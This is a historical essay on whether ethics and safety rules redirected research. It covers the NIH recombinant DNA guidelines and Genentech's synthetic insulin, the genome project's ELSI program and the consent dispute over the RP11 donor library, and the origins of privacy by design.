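If a laboratory with an NIH grant wanted to copy a rat gene in *E. coli*, the simplest way was a "shotgun" experiment. The researchers would cut up all of the rat's DNA, insert the fragments into plasmids, put the plasmids into bacteria, and search the colonies for one that carried the gene. Most of the other colonies would contain rat DNA that nobody had examined, perhaps including a dormant virus. The committee was more concerned about those unknown fragments than about the gene the researchers wanted.

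NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines* (1976) set the following requirements for this experiment and its close relatives.

| DNA that the laboratory starts from | Required containment in 1976 |
|---|---|
| Random fragments from a rat | P3 with EK2 |
| A rat gene purified to 99% and free of harmful genes | P2 with EK2, or P3 with EK1 |
| A rat gene already copied, studied and shown to be harmless | P2 with EK1, with NIH approval |
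| Random fragments from adult human tissue | P4 with EK2, or P3 with EK3 |
| Random fragments from human embryonic tissue | P3 with EK2 |

The rat experiment therefore needed a laboratory with controlled air pressure and a weakened bacterium that the NIH had certified. A researcher could avoid some of these requirements by purifying the gene first, because fewer stray fragments meant fewer chances of copying something dangerous. Starting from messenger RNA, the working copy that a cell makes of an active gene, was not enough by itself. Cloning DNA made from that RNA in a test tube still counted as a shotgun experiment unless the DNA was pure.

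Human DNA was much harder to use. No EK3 system existed by January 1977, so in practice a shotgun experiment on adult human tissue required one of the few P4 laboratories. The committee treated human and monkey DNA as the riskiest because any virus in it might already be able to infect people.

The December 1978 revision allowed researchers to clone random fragments of rat or human DNA under P2 containment with an EK2 host. From January 1980, P1 and EK1 were enough for nearly all cloning in *E. coli* K-12. An experiment that had required a specially ventilated suite three and a half years earlier could then be done on an ordinary bench.

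Two developments brought the containment levels down. In June 1977, experts at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, agreed that the E. coli strain K-12 was harmless and that inserting foreign DNA could not make it cause disease. The same year, biologists discovered that introns, stretches of DNA that do not code for protein, interrupt many animal genes. Bacteria cannot remove introns, so they usually could not make a working protein from a natural animal gene, even a dangerous one. The discovery of introns came from curiosity about genes, not from the safety rules.

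Even so, revision was slow at first. The 1976 guidelines had no clear procedure for changing them, and the changes the committee proposed in September 1977 took 15 months to become rules. After 1978 the NIH revised the rules about every three months, usually to loosen them.

### Weakened bacteria and certified carriers

The guidelines also created a new kind of work, because someone had to make the weakened bacteria they required. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama who sat on the advisory committee, built a strain called chi-1776. It needed nutrients that only a laboratory would supply and died on contact with bile. By January 1977 the NIH had certified it for use with two plasmids, pSC101 and pCR1, and had also certified one modified virus that infects bacteria.

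Before Asilomar, biologists chose bacteria that grew quickly and took up DNA easily. Curtiss had to breed one that would die as soon as someone spilled it. Other researchers had to submit data on how long their own strains survived, which the committee examined. Few people would have done this research without the debate. But most laboratories replaced one strain of K-12 with another and kept looking for the same genes, so for them the change was one of procedure.

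The guidelines did less to persuade biologists to abandon *E. coli*. Critics objected that a bacterium whose relatives live in every human gut was a poor choice for risky experiments. The committee therefore urged scientists to develop alternatives and published an appendix on the advantages of *Bacillus subtilis*, a soil bacterium that rarely causes disease. By 1983, according to Talbot, most recombinant DNA experiments still used the K-12 strain of *E. coli*. Researchers knew it far better than any alternative, and falling containment levels had removed the main reason to switch.

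Scientists also took on the new task of measuring the risks. In 1975 two British microbiologists, H. Williams Smith and E. S. Anderson, each published a study of how K-12 fared in the human intestine, and the NIH drew on both. NIH scientists then put DNA from polyoma, a mouse virus, into weakened *E. coli* and fed the bacteria to mice. They had to do this in a P4 laboratory, and a local resident sued unsuccessfully to stop them. The results, published in 1979, showed no infection in mice that had swallowed the bacteria. That year the NIH also adopted a formal plan for assessing risks, which it updated in 1981.

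By then the guidelines had loosened considerably. In a memoir published after he left the NIH, Fredrickson complains that the Asilomar rules severely limited experiments and "paradoxically hobbled determination of the actual risks". An experiment to test whether a type of work was dangerous had to meet the same conditions as work already known to be dangerous. Risk assessment became a small new branch of research but did little to direct the rest of biology.

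### Experiments that waited or moved

In early 1977 Axel Ullrich, a postdoctoral researcher in Howard Goodman's laboratory at UCSF, was trying to copy the rat gene for insulin, the hormone that people with diabetes lack. This was almost exactly the experiment described above, so he needed an EK2 system that the NIH had certified. He used a new plasmid from Boyer's laboratory, pBR322, believing it was approved. The committee had recommended approval, but the director had not yet certified the plasmid.

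Yi found the dates in a report that UCSF sent to the NIH the following year. Ullrich worked with pBR322 from 16 January to 3 March. The laboratory discovered the breach on 4 February but went on studying the bacteria for another month, long enough to show that one colony contained part of the insulin gene. The scientists eventually destroyed the bacteria and published a result obtained with pMB9, a plasmid that the NIH had certified. Some people suspected that the scientists had not repeated the experiment, because they finished only three weeks after the certification.

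An observer who spent time in Boyer's laboratory during the insulin race wrote that among its young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules". That is close to the decoupling of policy from practice that Meyer and Rowan described. But the rules still had effects. The laboratory lost its first successful clones, the university had to investigate, and *Science* reported the breach to the profession. The rules delayed the copying of the rat insulin gene by a few weeks or months, but they did not influence the choice of insulin. pBR322 was soon certified and became one of the most widely used plasmids in biology.

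Other researchers moved their work to a different laboratory. Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard was also trying to copy the human insulin gene, and work with human DNA required a P4 laboratory. The Cambridge council had accepted its board's report in February 1977, so the NIH rules applied there along with the city's additions. Gilbert's team took its materials to a P4 laboratory in Britain in 1978 but obtained only rat genes. The rules delayed the team and made it travel, but its members kept working on the same problem with the same method.

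### Did the rules push Genentech towards synthetic genes?

Genentech, which Boyer founded with the investor Robert Swanson in April 1976, is the best candidate for a case in which the guidelines changed the method. The company wanted to make human insulin in bacteria, since patients then depended on insulin from pigs and cattle. Goodman and Gilbert tried to copy the insulin gene from human or animal tissue. Genentech instead had chemists build it one chemical letter at a time, working backwards from the known structure of the protein.

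The synthetic route had an advantage under the guidelines because a gene assembled in a test tube contained neither the unknown fragments nor the hidden viruses that worried the committee. Yi argues that this advantage decided the choice of route. Boyer had seen breaches derail experiments and did not want to work in a P4 laboratory. In February 1977 he arranged for Arthur Riggs and Keiichi Itakura, of the City of Hope hospital near Los Angeles, to synthesise the gene. Riggs recalled in 2005 that the controversy "actually influenced a change in the plan".

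In December 1977 the group announced that bacteria had made somatostatin, a small human hormone, from a synthetic gene. By September 1978 they had made insulin the same way, and the drug company Eli Lilly signed a contract with Genentech. Yi concludes that without Asilomar someone else might have made insulin first.

Genentech also gave Riggs and Itakura a way to pay for an experiment they already wanted to do. Itakura was an expert in synthesising DNA, and the two had worked with Boyer's laboratory to copy a short piece of synthetic DNA in bacteria. Before their contract with Genentech, they had asked the NIH for money to build a somatostatin gene, but the NIH had turned them down.

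Somatostatin was also well suited to the method. It has only 14 amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. Three letters of DNA specify each amino acid, so its gene needs only 42 letters plus start and stop signals. Human insulin has two chains, of 21 and 30 amino acids. Chemists of the time could make genes of that size, though with great effort.

A synthetic gene had advantages unrelated to containment. Human cells make insulin by trimming a longer chain, which bacteria cannot do, so a gene copied from human tissue would have yielded the wrong product. With synthetic DNA, Riggs and Itakura could encode exactly the two chains they wanted and choose codons that *E. coli* translates well. Genentech also needed a quick success to show investors, and the method produced patents that, in Yi's account, became fundamental to the industry. Goodman's laboratory, by contrast, faced doubts about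 whether it could patent clones made in breach of the rules.

The guidelines did not bind Genentech, a private company, but they did bind the university and the hospital where its first experiments took place, because both received federal money. Genentech could probably have avoided the rules by building its own laboratory sooner, but it had little money, and its reputation would have suffered if the public had learned it was evading them.

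Goodman and Gilbert provide a partial comparison. They worked entirely in universities and so faced stricter obligations than Genentech, yet both continued to pursue natural genes. The rules therefore did not make the synthetic method inevitable. The difference seems to have been that Boyer already knew chemists who could build a gene and wanted to.

Genentech's next large project supports the same conclusion, though not conclusively. Human growth hormone has 191 amino acids, which made its gene too long for chemists of the day to synthesize easily. In 1979 the company reported making the hormone from a gene with a synthetic beginning and a much longer remainder from human tissue. Genentech used synthesis where it worked best. But by 1979 the NIH had also stopped requiring P4 for human DNA, so either technical convenience or the looser rules could explain the choice.

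Riggs's remark is the most direct evidence that the rules mattered, but it is a participant's explanation of his own motives, which Gläser and Laudel consider weak evidence, and he made it almost thirty years later. Still, it fits the dates and Boyer's known dislike of P4 work, and Riggs had little reason to give regulators credit for a method he had helped to invent. The most plausible reading is that the guidelines pushed the company toward a method it already found attractive. If so, they changed the method used at one company for perhaps two years. They did not change the problem, since Goodman and Gilbert were also working on how to make human insulin in bacteria.

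### A delay of two or three years

LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who served three terms on the advisory committee, estimates in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that the restrictions set recombinant DNA research back by two or three years at most. Walters thinks the caution was prudent, so he has some reason to keep the estimate low. Maxine Singer, who had helped to organise Asilomar, was already worried by early 1979 that the rules were not loosening quickly enough. In 1980 and 1981, some of the meeting's other organisers wanted to abolish the committee and replace the mandatory guidelines with a voluntary code. These objections came from some of the people most committed to the rules, which suggests that the delay did hold back research.

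Nobody can measure the delay exactly, because there was no comparable country without rules. Britain wrote its own guidelines, which Singer judged similar to the American ones, except that they prohibited no experiment outright. Other industrial countries faced the same problem and relaxed their policies at roughly the same pace. A biologist who wanted to avoid containment rules entirely would have had to leave the main centres of molecular biology.

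Research plans from before the debate give a rough idea of what biologists would have done without the guidelines. Biologists pursued the same goals after the debate. In 1969, before anyone had joined DNA from different species, the Stanford graduate student Peter Lobban proposed using bacteria to mass-produce human hormones. Bacteria were making somatostatin in 1977 and insulin in 1978. Berg had wanted since about 1970 to use SV40 to carry foreign genes into animal cells. That plan provoked much argument, but in 1979 his laboratory used the virus to put a rabbit gene into monkey cells.

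This is strong evidence that the guidelines did not redirect the field as a whole. If they had changed which problems biologists worked on, some of these plans should have disappeared or lost their leading place. Instead, the plans were delayed or moved to another laboratory. A few lost projects are harder to rule out, since a researcher who abandoned an idea in 1976 because no P4 laboratory would take them might have left no record. Mertz's decision is known only because Berg became famous and historians investigated.

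Changes in procedure lasted longer. Most researchers who handled tumour viruses stopped pipetting by mouth and began to build safer laboratories. Universities still have the biosafety committees that the guidelines required, and since 1978 each committee has had to include at least two members from outside the institution. These changes made research safer, whether or not the rules affected anyone's choice of experiment.

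The speed of the relaxation does not show that the guidelines failed. The committee had promised to lower the containment levels if the evidence allowed, and by 1983 researchers had copied millions of pieces of DNA without any demonstrated harm. A prohibition that lasts only until scientists understand a risk will normally delay research rather than redirect it. Curtiss and his colleagues wanted biologists to do the same experiments safely. To redirect the field, the participants at Asilomar would have had to ask which experiments were worth doing.

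### What Asilomar left out

The organisers of the Asilomar meeting deliberately did not ask that question. When David Baltimore opened the meeting, he excluded the genetic engineering of people and the military use of the technique, because the organisers feared that disputes about values and politics would overwhelm the technical discussion. The planners had also considered inviting Ethan Signer, the MIT biologist whose lectures had impressed Mertz, but did not invite him after he offered to speak about eugenics and who controls the direction of research.

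Critics such as the sociologist Sheldon Krimsky describe the Asilomar meeting as too technocratic because experts on the hazards decided what counted as a hazard and excluded everyone else who might be affected. This helps to explain why the research agenda hardly changed, since the participants regulated laboratory work but let researchers keep choosing which problems to study.

They also avoided the subject of money. In November 1974 Stanford applied for a patent on the basic method for joining and copying DNA, naming as inventors Cohen and Boyer, who had both signed the July letter. Berg learned of the application a few weeks before the meeting and worried about the effect of publicity. Cobb thinks that if the application had become widely known, the attempt at self-regulation would have looked like a way to get rich quickly. Cobb (2025) adds in *Money and murder* that several companies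 had sent representatives to the meeting.

Cohen later argued that the patent could make the technique safer, because Stanford would require licensed companies to follow the NIH guidelines. That would have extended the rules to the private laboratories that Congress had failed to regulate. But Stanford's licensing manager had conceded in 1974 that scientists' restraint, not the patent, was the main safeguard. Yi also finds little evidence in the insulin race that patents controlled anyone's conduct.

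Defenders reply that only a narrow meeting could have reached a decision. The 50th anniversary meeting gives them some support. In February 2025, about 300 people from six continents met at Asilomar to discuss the future of biotechnology, this time including social scientists, activists, artists and Indigenous participants. They discussed most of what the first meeting had avoided, including biological weapons and the ownership of discoveries. They published 27 statements, each needing the support of only a tenth of the participants, and did not try to agree on one set of rules. By contrast, the 1975 meeting took three and a half days to produce a scheme that the NIH could turn into rules.

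Scheffler (2025) offers a different defence in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, a history of regulation around Boston. He argues that the local rules that grew out of the debate did not hinder research but made commercial biotechnology possible there. Greater Boston now has the world's densest concentration of biotechnology companies. On this account, the debate did affect the direction of biology, but by leading to more research using the technique that the critics feared. It is hard to know how much the local rules contributed, because the area already had Harvard, MIT and plenty of investors.

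The anniversary also sharpened the dispute over what Asilomar shows about scientists governing themselves. Walters sees a model for introducing any new technology, with open records and an advisory committee that learned as it went. Hurlbut thinks the meeting's real legacy is this model rather than any particular rule. He considers celebrating it harmful because scientists cite it to justify keeping decisions among themselves.

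The record of the 1970s cannot settle this question. Researchers were willing to postpone experiments they wanted to do, which counts in favour of self-governance. But the delay was short, Congress was watching, the NIH controlled most of their funding, and the danger turned out to be very small. Researchers never had to decide whether to permanently give up a valuable line of research.

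## Did the genome project's ethics program change genome research?

The Human Genome Project's ethics program, ELSI, began when James Watson, answering a reporter's question, promised to spend 3 to 5% of the project's budget on ethics. According to Juengst (1996), in *Self-Critical Federal Science?*, this surprised the congressional subcommittee that funded the NIH as much as it surprised biologists, though many people later assumed that Congress had imposed the idea. Juengst ran the NIH's ELSI branch from 1990 to 1994, so he knew the program well and had a stake in its reputation.

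The NIH planned to spend 3% of its genome budget on ethics work at first and 5% within three years. The Department of Energy, which ran the other American branch of the project, hesitated. *The Ethical, Legal, and Social Implications Program* (Hanna 1995), a critical chapter for the Institute of Medicine, reports Watson's warning that Congress "will chop your head off" if the department paid for no ethics work. The department set aside 3%. In 1993 Congress made 5% the legal minimum for the NIH.

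Some of Watson's colleagues thought the money was wasted, and one senior NIH official complained of subsidising "self-styled 'ethicists'". Critics of genetics were also suspicious of the program. The Council for Responsible Genetics, a group with roots in the recombinant DNA debate, announced that it would not apply for ELSI grants because it wanted to keep its views independent.

Juengst reads Watson's motives in two ways. On the more generous reading, molecular biologists had learned from the recombinant DNA debate that public discussion of their work was part of the job. On the other, geneticists needed public trust, and policies that protected people from the misuse of genetic information would make genetics easier to pursue. Both readings presuppose that the human genome was worth sequencing. ELSI would not fund work on whether the money could do more good elsewhere, so from the start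 its founders had largely ruled out changing which problems scientists chose to study.

The ethics program had no power over laboratories. Scholars proposed projects, outside reviewers ranked them, and the NIH paid for the best. A Working Group of seven advisers suggested topics and discussed policy for the NIH and the Department of Energy, but it could not stop or amend a sequencing project. By contrast, the NIH could withdraw grants from biologists who broke the recombinant DNA guidelines.

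The ethics program's funding was large by the standards of philosophy but small by those of genetics. By 1993 the NIH program had spent just over $10 million, about as much as one genome researcher, Eric Lander, received that year. By late 1999 the two agencies had spent more than $76 million on over 285 projects, according to the ELSI Research Planning and Evaluation Group's *A Review and Analysis of the Ethical, Legal, and Social Implications* (2000).

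### A new field, new laws and new clinical studies

ELSI grants created a field of scholarship. The sociologist Stephen Hilgartner first studied how the genome project affected small laboratories and later wrote about how the project set its priorities. The historian Lily Kay used ELSI support to criticise the idea of the genome as a text that scientists could read. Juengst cites both to answer the fear that grants would buy critics' silence.

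Asked whether the genome project would distort molecular biology, Lander replied, "It is much more likely to distort research in bioethics." If the set-aside redirected anyone's research, it was most likely bioethicists' research. But part of the growth in that research probably came from funding people already working in the area. Hanna found that the first grants, worth nearly $900,000, went to eight men who had already published widely on the topics they proposed to study.

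The effects on law are real but hard to credit to ELSI alone. In 1991 the Working Group asked the federal commission that enforces employment law to protect people who were genetically at risk of a disease but not yet ill. The commission refused, and Hanna recorded that none of the group's recommendations had entered its rules. Juengst, writing a little later, reported that the commission had changed its position after three years of argument among the commission, ELSI grantees, a Senate committee and the Justice Department. A timeline from the Department of Energy (2022) lists this change alongside a 1996 law that barred insurers from using genetic information in certain decisions about eligibility for health insurance.

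The best-known law, the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008, forbids American health insurers and employers to discriminate based on genetic information, though it doesn't cover life insurance. An ELSI task force had argued in 1993 that health insurers should not use anyone's past, present or future health to deny coverage. The Clinton administration put the task force's recommendations into its health reform bill, which failed. ELSI scholars therefore helped make the case for such a law years before Congress acted. But Congress's technology office and the insurance industry were studying the same problem, in some cases earlier, so a similar law might well have passed without ELSI. The law also fits the self-interested reading of Watson's motives, because people who don't fear losing their insurance are more willing to take part in genetic studies.

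ELSI had a clearer effect on how clinical researchers evaluate genetic tests. After geneticists found the gene for cystic fibrosis, a fatal inherited disease, laboratories could test healthy people to see whether they might pass it on. In late 1991 the NIH gave eight institutions a total of $1 million to study whether people understood their results and whether the test caused distress or discrimination. Hanna thought these studies came too late to influence policy, because the technology office had published its own report in August 1992 and use of the test was already spreading.

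Yet Hanna and Juengst agree that the studies set a precedent. Researchers had usually asked whether a new test was accurate, safe and medically useful, and now some also measured how it affected patients psychologically and how it affected their families. The National Cancer Institute joined ELSI in funding similar studies of tests for cancer risk, and other NIH institutes began comparable work. This was a change of method among researchers who evaluate tests, but not among those who sequence DNA.

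The 2000 review says that guidance on caring for people at high genetic risk "would almost certainly not have occurred" without the cancer studies. It adds in brackets that without them the guidance might merely have been less carefully thought out, which is a much weaker claim and probably a safer one.

### Rules for studying families

Juengst argues that ELSI's most successful practical work concerned how genome research was conducted, a subject not on its original agenda. To find a disease gene, geneticists often compare the DNA of many relatives, some ill and some healthy. Federal rules for research on people contained little about such families. Geneticists did not know whether they should ask one cousin to recruit another, or what to do with a family tree when one person on it withdrew from the study.

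Scientists and patients' groups raised these questions at an ELSI conference in February 1991. At a second meeting, in June 1992, participants found that research teams had each worked out their own answers, some of which conflicted. That October the NIH genome centre and the federal office that protects research subjects called in geneticists, ethicists and ELSI grantees to write better advice. The advice became a new chapter in the handbook that the office sent to every institutional review board, the committee at a university or hospital that must approve research on people. Some leading institutions, including Johns Hopkins University, wrote stricter rules as soon as they heard the advice was coming.

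The discussion then spread to other practices:

- Many geneticists altered family trees before publication so that readers could not recognise the family. An association of journal editors condemned the practice, drawing closely on the arguments of Madison Powers, a philosopher with an ELSI grant.
- Researchers at the Centers for Disease Control realised that they had been making cell lines for genetic studies from blood that people had given for a national health survey. Nobody had asked the donors about genetic research.

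Two joint workshops on stored blood and tissue followed. According to a bibliography from the Online Ethics Center, the resulting 1995 report framed later policy because it called for formal consent even for samples that researchers could not link to a name. The 2000 review describes fundamental shifts in how geneticists viewed old samples. But David Korn argued in *Dangerous Intersections*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that stricter protections could obstruct medical research that depended on stored samples. His objection suggests that the proposals would have changed what laboratories could do.

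The Human Genome Diversity Project is Juengst's most ambitious example. Population geneticists proposed collecting DNA from 500 of the world's isolated indigenous populations to study human migration and evolution. At a workshop in March 1993, the historian Bill Schneider, who had used ELSI support to study earlier research on blood and race, predicted a political backlash in poorer countries. The backlash came, and the NIH and the Department of Energy declined to go ahead until the organisers had better relations with the people they wanted to study. Juengst presents this as a case of ethics holding back a powerful research program.

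This ELSI case came closest to changing a research problem, but Schneider only predicted the opposition. Indigenous organisations would have objected anyway. Geneticists also kept the idea, and in 2002 a research centre in Paris opened a much smaller collection, with cell lines from about a thousand people. The family studies are better evidence for Juengst's case, since he can point to the meetings, the people and the published chapter. But only procedure changed, and geneticists went on looking for the same disease genes in the same kinds of families.

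### Whose DNA did the laboratories sequence?

The ethics program's most likely effect on the genome project's own science came just after Juengst wrote. To sequence a genome in the 1990s, scientists cut a person's DNA into fragments of 100,000 to 200,000 letters and put each fragment into a bacterium, which copied it as it multiplied. The collection of bacteria, called a clone library, held the whole genome in pieces. Laboratories around the world received copies of the library and divided up the sequencing.

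In the spring of 1996, project leaders learned that scientists had built several of these DNA libraries without donors' informed consent or review board approval. Undark's *Haunting the Human Genome Project* (2024) uses more than 100 emails, letters and other records to reconstruct what followed. One library seems to have come from the body of a 19-year-old who had died by suicide. The family had given the body to science but had not specifically agreed to its use in the genome project. According to rumour, other DNA came from the project's own scientists.

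In August 1996 Francis Collins, Watson's successor at the NIH, and Aristides Patrinos of the Department of Energy issued new rules, reprinted in the *DOE Human Genome Program Report*. Laboratories were to build new libraries from new donors who gave informed consent. A review board would approve each library, and the laboratory would choose one sample at random from several, so that neither scientists nor donors could tell whose DNA it was. The first complete sequence would combine DNA from several people, which would give outsiders less reason to try to identify any of them. Scientists could keep using the old libraries only for small parts of the sequence, and only with consent, a review board's approval and the funder's agreement.

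Unlike the ELSI grants, these rules set conditions on laboratory funding. Anyone the two agencies paid to build a new library had to submit the recruitment plan and consent form for approval before approaching donors.

#### The volunteers from Buffalo

Pieter de Jong, who built DNA libraries at the Roswell Park Cancer Institute in Buffalo, New York, advertised for volunteers in a local newspaper in March 1997. Ten men and ten women responded. A genetic counsellor explained the risks, obtained their consent and numbered the blood samples without recording which number belonged to whom. De Jong then picked one man's sample and one woman's at random. According to the consent form, the scientists expected to take no more than 10% of the final sequence from any one volunteer.

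By August 1997 de Jong's laboratory was distributing a library made from the man's sample. Scientists call both the library and the unknown donor RP11. The library was unusually good. *A bacterial artificial chromosome library for sequencing the complete human genome*, the paper that describes it, reports that of 169 clones checked, 11% had minor DNA rearrangements and none combined pieces from different parts of the genome.

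In May 1998 Craig Venter launched a company, later known as Celera Genomics, to sequence the genome before the public project could. That September the public project brought its deadline forward by two years, and its leaders began to favour taking 60 to 90% of the sequence from RP11. Collins had been uneasy since a colleague noticed the wording of the consent form. He observed that the word "expect" did not strictly forbid relying so heavily on RP11, and asked, "how far can we push this?"

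The anonymity rules made it hard to ask the donor or keep him informed about the use of his DNA. RP11 could have been any of the ten men, so the scientists would have had to contact all ten and hope that none objected. The 1996 rules had described the inability to contact donors again as a further protection for them.

In October 1998 Collins told the chair of Roswell Park's review board that a 10% limit would devastate the project's momentum. Days later the board voted unanimously against asking the donors again. It reasoned that the 10% was an expectation, not a guarantee, that a search might expose RP11, and that delaying a project of such medical value would itself be unethical.

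Scientists disagree about why the project abandoned the mosaic. Collins says that combining the DNA of ten people would have introduced errors, and that competition with Celera was not the main reason. Robert Waterston, who led one of the largest sequencing centres, calls the technical problem minor and says there was no time to wait for a second library. De Jong and Patrinos also mention the race with Celera. That October, another laboratory, at the California Institute of Technology, reported that the project had lost interest in new libraries. The dates and most of the witnesses' accounts suggest that the race was the main reason, though the technical problem was real.

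The project published its draft sequence in February 2001. Undark's records make it possible to compare the result with the rules.

| Rule of August 1996 | Draft sequence of 2001 |
|---|---|
| Several donors for the first sequence | About 74% came from RP11 |
| New donors, with consent and a review board's approval | RP11 met the rule, but his consent form had led him to expect a share of at most 10% |
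| Only small contributions from old libraries | Six old libraries each supplied between 1.6 and 4.3% |
| No new donors from laboratory staff | RP11 was an outside volunteer, but de Jong's own DNA, in four old libraries, supplied over 9% |
| No way to link donor and sequence | Nobody has identified RP11 |

The laboratories did change the DNA they sequenced. Most of the draft came from a volunteer recruited under the new rules, and less than a fifth came from the questionable libraries. The mosaic would have made the greatest difference to how they assembled the sequence, but little of it remained.

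#### How much of this was ELSI's doing?

People with ELSI experience helped shape the rules. The 1996 text quotes the review board handbook, which included the chapter that came out of the ELSI workshop, and the Department of Energy's timeline credits the joint ELSI Working Group with guidelines on consent for large-scale sequencing.

ELSI had been running for almost three years when de Jong made his first DNA libraries in the summer of 1993. He was in a hurry to apply for grants, so he and a visiting colleague gave their own blood. He recalls few ethical guardrails. ELSI was by then funding studies of genetic privacy, but none of that work had reached his laboratory, which was supplying the project with DNA.

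Federal regulations already required a review board to approve research on human subjects, so someone would probably have had to repair the libraries even without ELSI. The emails show other motives too. Project leaders feared that a donor might talk to the press or claim to own part of the genome. In one message, the head of the Californian library team recommended a patchwork because it would make such claims extremely difficult.

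The project would probably have wanted a new library for scientific reasons as well, because larger fragments made the work faster. But the donor was chosen at random because of the rules, and without that lottery the standard human genome would almost certainly have come from someone else. Laboratories compare other people's DNA against this standard, and in 2024 the donor, RP11, still supplied more than 70% of its most widely used versions. A 2010 study concluded that he had mixed African and European ancestry.

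The 1996 rules stated that any two people share about 99.9% of their sequence and that a donor's background would make no scientific difference. If they had been right about human variation, it would have mattered little that the standard sequence came mostly from one man. Geneticists have since argued that such a standard misses too much of human diversity. That is a scientific argument for the mosaic of donors that the project had planned for ethical reasons.

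RP11 probably came to little harm, because anyone with a sample of his DNA could match it to the sequence whether he had supplied 7% of it or 70%. But Paul Appelbaum, a specialist in medical ethics at Columbia University, objects that a reasonable volunteer would have taken the 10% as what the scientists intended. The draft paper also described the libraries as if all the donors had gone through a process like the one in Buffalo. The published account was closer to the rules than the laboratories' practice had been, a gap that Meyer and Rowan would have called decoupling.

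Consent rules became a permanent condition of sequencing. NHGRI's *Medical Sequencing Policy* (2008) required the institute to judge donors' consent adequate before accepting their samples for its large-scale program. The lasting change was procedural, as it was with recombinant DNA.

### The charge of irrelevance

In 1992, the sociologist Judith Swazey warned that ELSI would lose value if scientists came to regard its activities as "politically necessary but basically irrelevant appendages" to the genome project. Maynard Olson, who ran a sequencing laboratory, later told Undark that many of the project's technical experts were not very interested in the ethical questions.

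Hanna quoted Swazey and called ELSI a possible missed opportunity. In Hanna's view, the program's basic flaw was that it had no authority over policy and no clear way to get its findings to policymakers. Its grants produced academic journal articles that few legislators would read. Hanna also found that the Working Group had never directly examined how the genome project was affecting science. Only one grant, of $100,000, dealt with that subject. When the NIH tried to patent gene fragments, the dispute helped drive Watson from his post in 1992, and Congress asked its technology office rather than ELSI to study the question.

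A House committee reported in April 1992 that the project's ethics program, ELSI, had no process for turning research into recommendations, and it proposed a formal commission instead.

Juengst replied that ELSI worked better as an "un-commission". Genetic problems arise in hospitals, courts, insurance companies and laboratories, and no single committee could have settled them all. A community of experts could take each problem to whoever could act on it. The family studies had succeeded this way, through people nobody had planned to involve in the policy. Juengst added that many of the critics wanted a new national ethics commission and so had reason to stress that ELSI could not do the job.

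This answers the complaint about policy better than the complaint about science. Juengst himself observes that the Working Group's four priorities (clinical testing, privacy, discrimination and education) all concerned what happened after the research. Genome scientists grumbled that the group was "losing touch with genome science", and some asked for more scientists on it so that it would deal with researchers' own problems.

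In 1996 Collins and Patrinos asked an outside joint NIH/DOE committee to examine the arrangement. The committee found that the Working Group's task was too broad and its purpose unclear, and reported serious concerns about its independence and resources. Some people had complained that staff at the NIH genome centre did not share enough information with the group, but others strongly disagreed, and the committee did not settle the matter. It proposed moving policy questions to a new body under the Secretary of Health and Human Services. But it called keeping the research grants inside the genome project essential, because that kept ethical research in touch with real scientific questions.

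The Working Group stopped advising the programs in 1997. A planning group then reviewed the grants and acknowledged in 2000 that some early projects had done little more than identify issues and start discussion among ELSI scholars, but it thought later ones were beginning to affect medicine and policy. This improvement is hard to verify because, as the group also acknowledged, the agencies had no effective way to track what a project produced after its grant ended. The genome programs' own advisory councils had appointed the group, so its favourable judgements deserve more caution than its criticisms.

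### Did the separation help or hurt?

The separation weakened the ethics program's ability to change genome research. ELSI scholars could study, criticise and advise on sequencing, but laboratories could ignore them without penalty. Their work affected laboratories when a body with power took it up, as the review boards did with family studies and the two funding agencies did with donor consent. Advocates of responsible innovation later drew a similar lesson when they asked scientists to respond to ethical advice as well as pay for it.

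Keeping the ethics program separate from decisions about sequencing had advantages. Because outside reviewers chose the grants, scholars could criticise the genome project while receiving its money. One geneticist said it was the only federal science program he had seen that "feeds the dogs that bite it". Political pressure led the NIH to cancel an approved ELSI conference grant, but the grant was restored after a national controversy. A program with a veto over sequencing would have had far more enemies, and its members would have had to agree on decisions. Congress had created an ethics advisory committee with a broad remit in 1985, but disagreements about abortion ended it before it issued any reports.

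ELSI has probably survived more because of the 5% rule than because of its separation, since the rule makes the program grow with the institute's budget and no director can quietly drop it. Before adjusting for inflation, the set-aside for fiscal 2023 was about two-fifths of what the NIH spent on ELSI in the program's first decade. The institute's May 2026 proposal to renew the grants would keep the basic 1990 design, in which scholars apply for money to study genetics and have no authority over geneticists.

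The genome project could have kept its ethics grants separate from the laboratories without leaving enforcement to the laboratories' sponsors. In 1996 Collins signed the rule that the first human sequence should come from several donors. Two years later, the project he led could meet its new deadline only by relying on one donor, and he made the case for this to the review board. The ELSI Working Group no longer existed, and its successor's job was to review grants. Among the project's leading scientists, the surviving written protest came from Olson, who told Collins that November that he was distressed to hear a colleague argue that the consent form did not mean what it said.

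## Did privacy by design change what engineers and researchers build?

The ELSI program paid scholars to study genetics from the outside, whereas privacy by design directly requires engineers to change the systems they build. But by the time regulators adopted this principle, cryptographers had already been designing ways to protect privacy for more than a decade.

In 1981 David Chaum, a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, described how to send electronic mail so that nobody watching the network could tell who was writing to whom. The sender encrypts the message in several layers and sends it through a chain of computers that Chaum called mixes. Each mix strips off one layer, collects a batch of messages and forwards them in a different order. An eavesdropper can match sender and recipient only if every mix in the chain cooperates. Chaum then designed digital money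 that a bank could recognise as genuine without learning who had spent it, and warned in 1985 that computers were laying the foundation for a "dossier society". His motive was plainly ethical, but he did not take the problem from a campaign, law or funder. DigiCash, the company he founded to sell the money, attracted limited interest from customers and went bankrupt in 1998.

*Privacy Engineering in the Wild* (Iwaya, Babar and Rashid, 2022) traces privacy engineering back to tools of this kind. In a 1995 report, the Dutch data protection authority and the office of Ontario's privacy commissioner gave these tools a common name, privacy-enhancing technologies. Ann Cavoukian, who worked in the Ontario office and later ran it, developed general principles from the tools. She held that engineers should prevent invasions of privacy instead of remedying them, make the protective setting the default,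 and treat privacy as compatible with full functionality. She deliberately left the technique open, writing that there is "no single way to implement" the idea (quoted in Samarin, Narla and colleagues, *Defining Privacy Engineering as a Profession*).

European law also moved towards the idea gradually. The legal commentary *Data Protection by Design and by Default* notes that the preamble to the 1995 Data Protection Directive already mentioned protective measures at the design stage, though mainly for security. Article 25 of the 2016 General Data Protection Regulation goes further. It requires whoever decides why and how to process personal data to build in safeguards, both when choosing the system and when running it. Its examples are pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes, and data minimisation, which means using no more personal data than the purpose requires. The duty falls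 on the organisation that uses the data, so a company that only writes software for sale is not directly bound. Fines for a breach can reach €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

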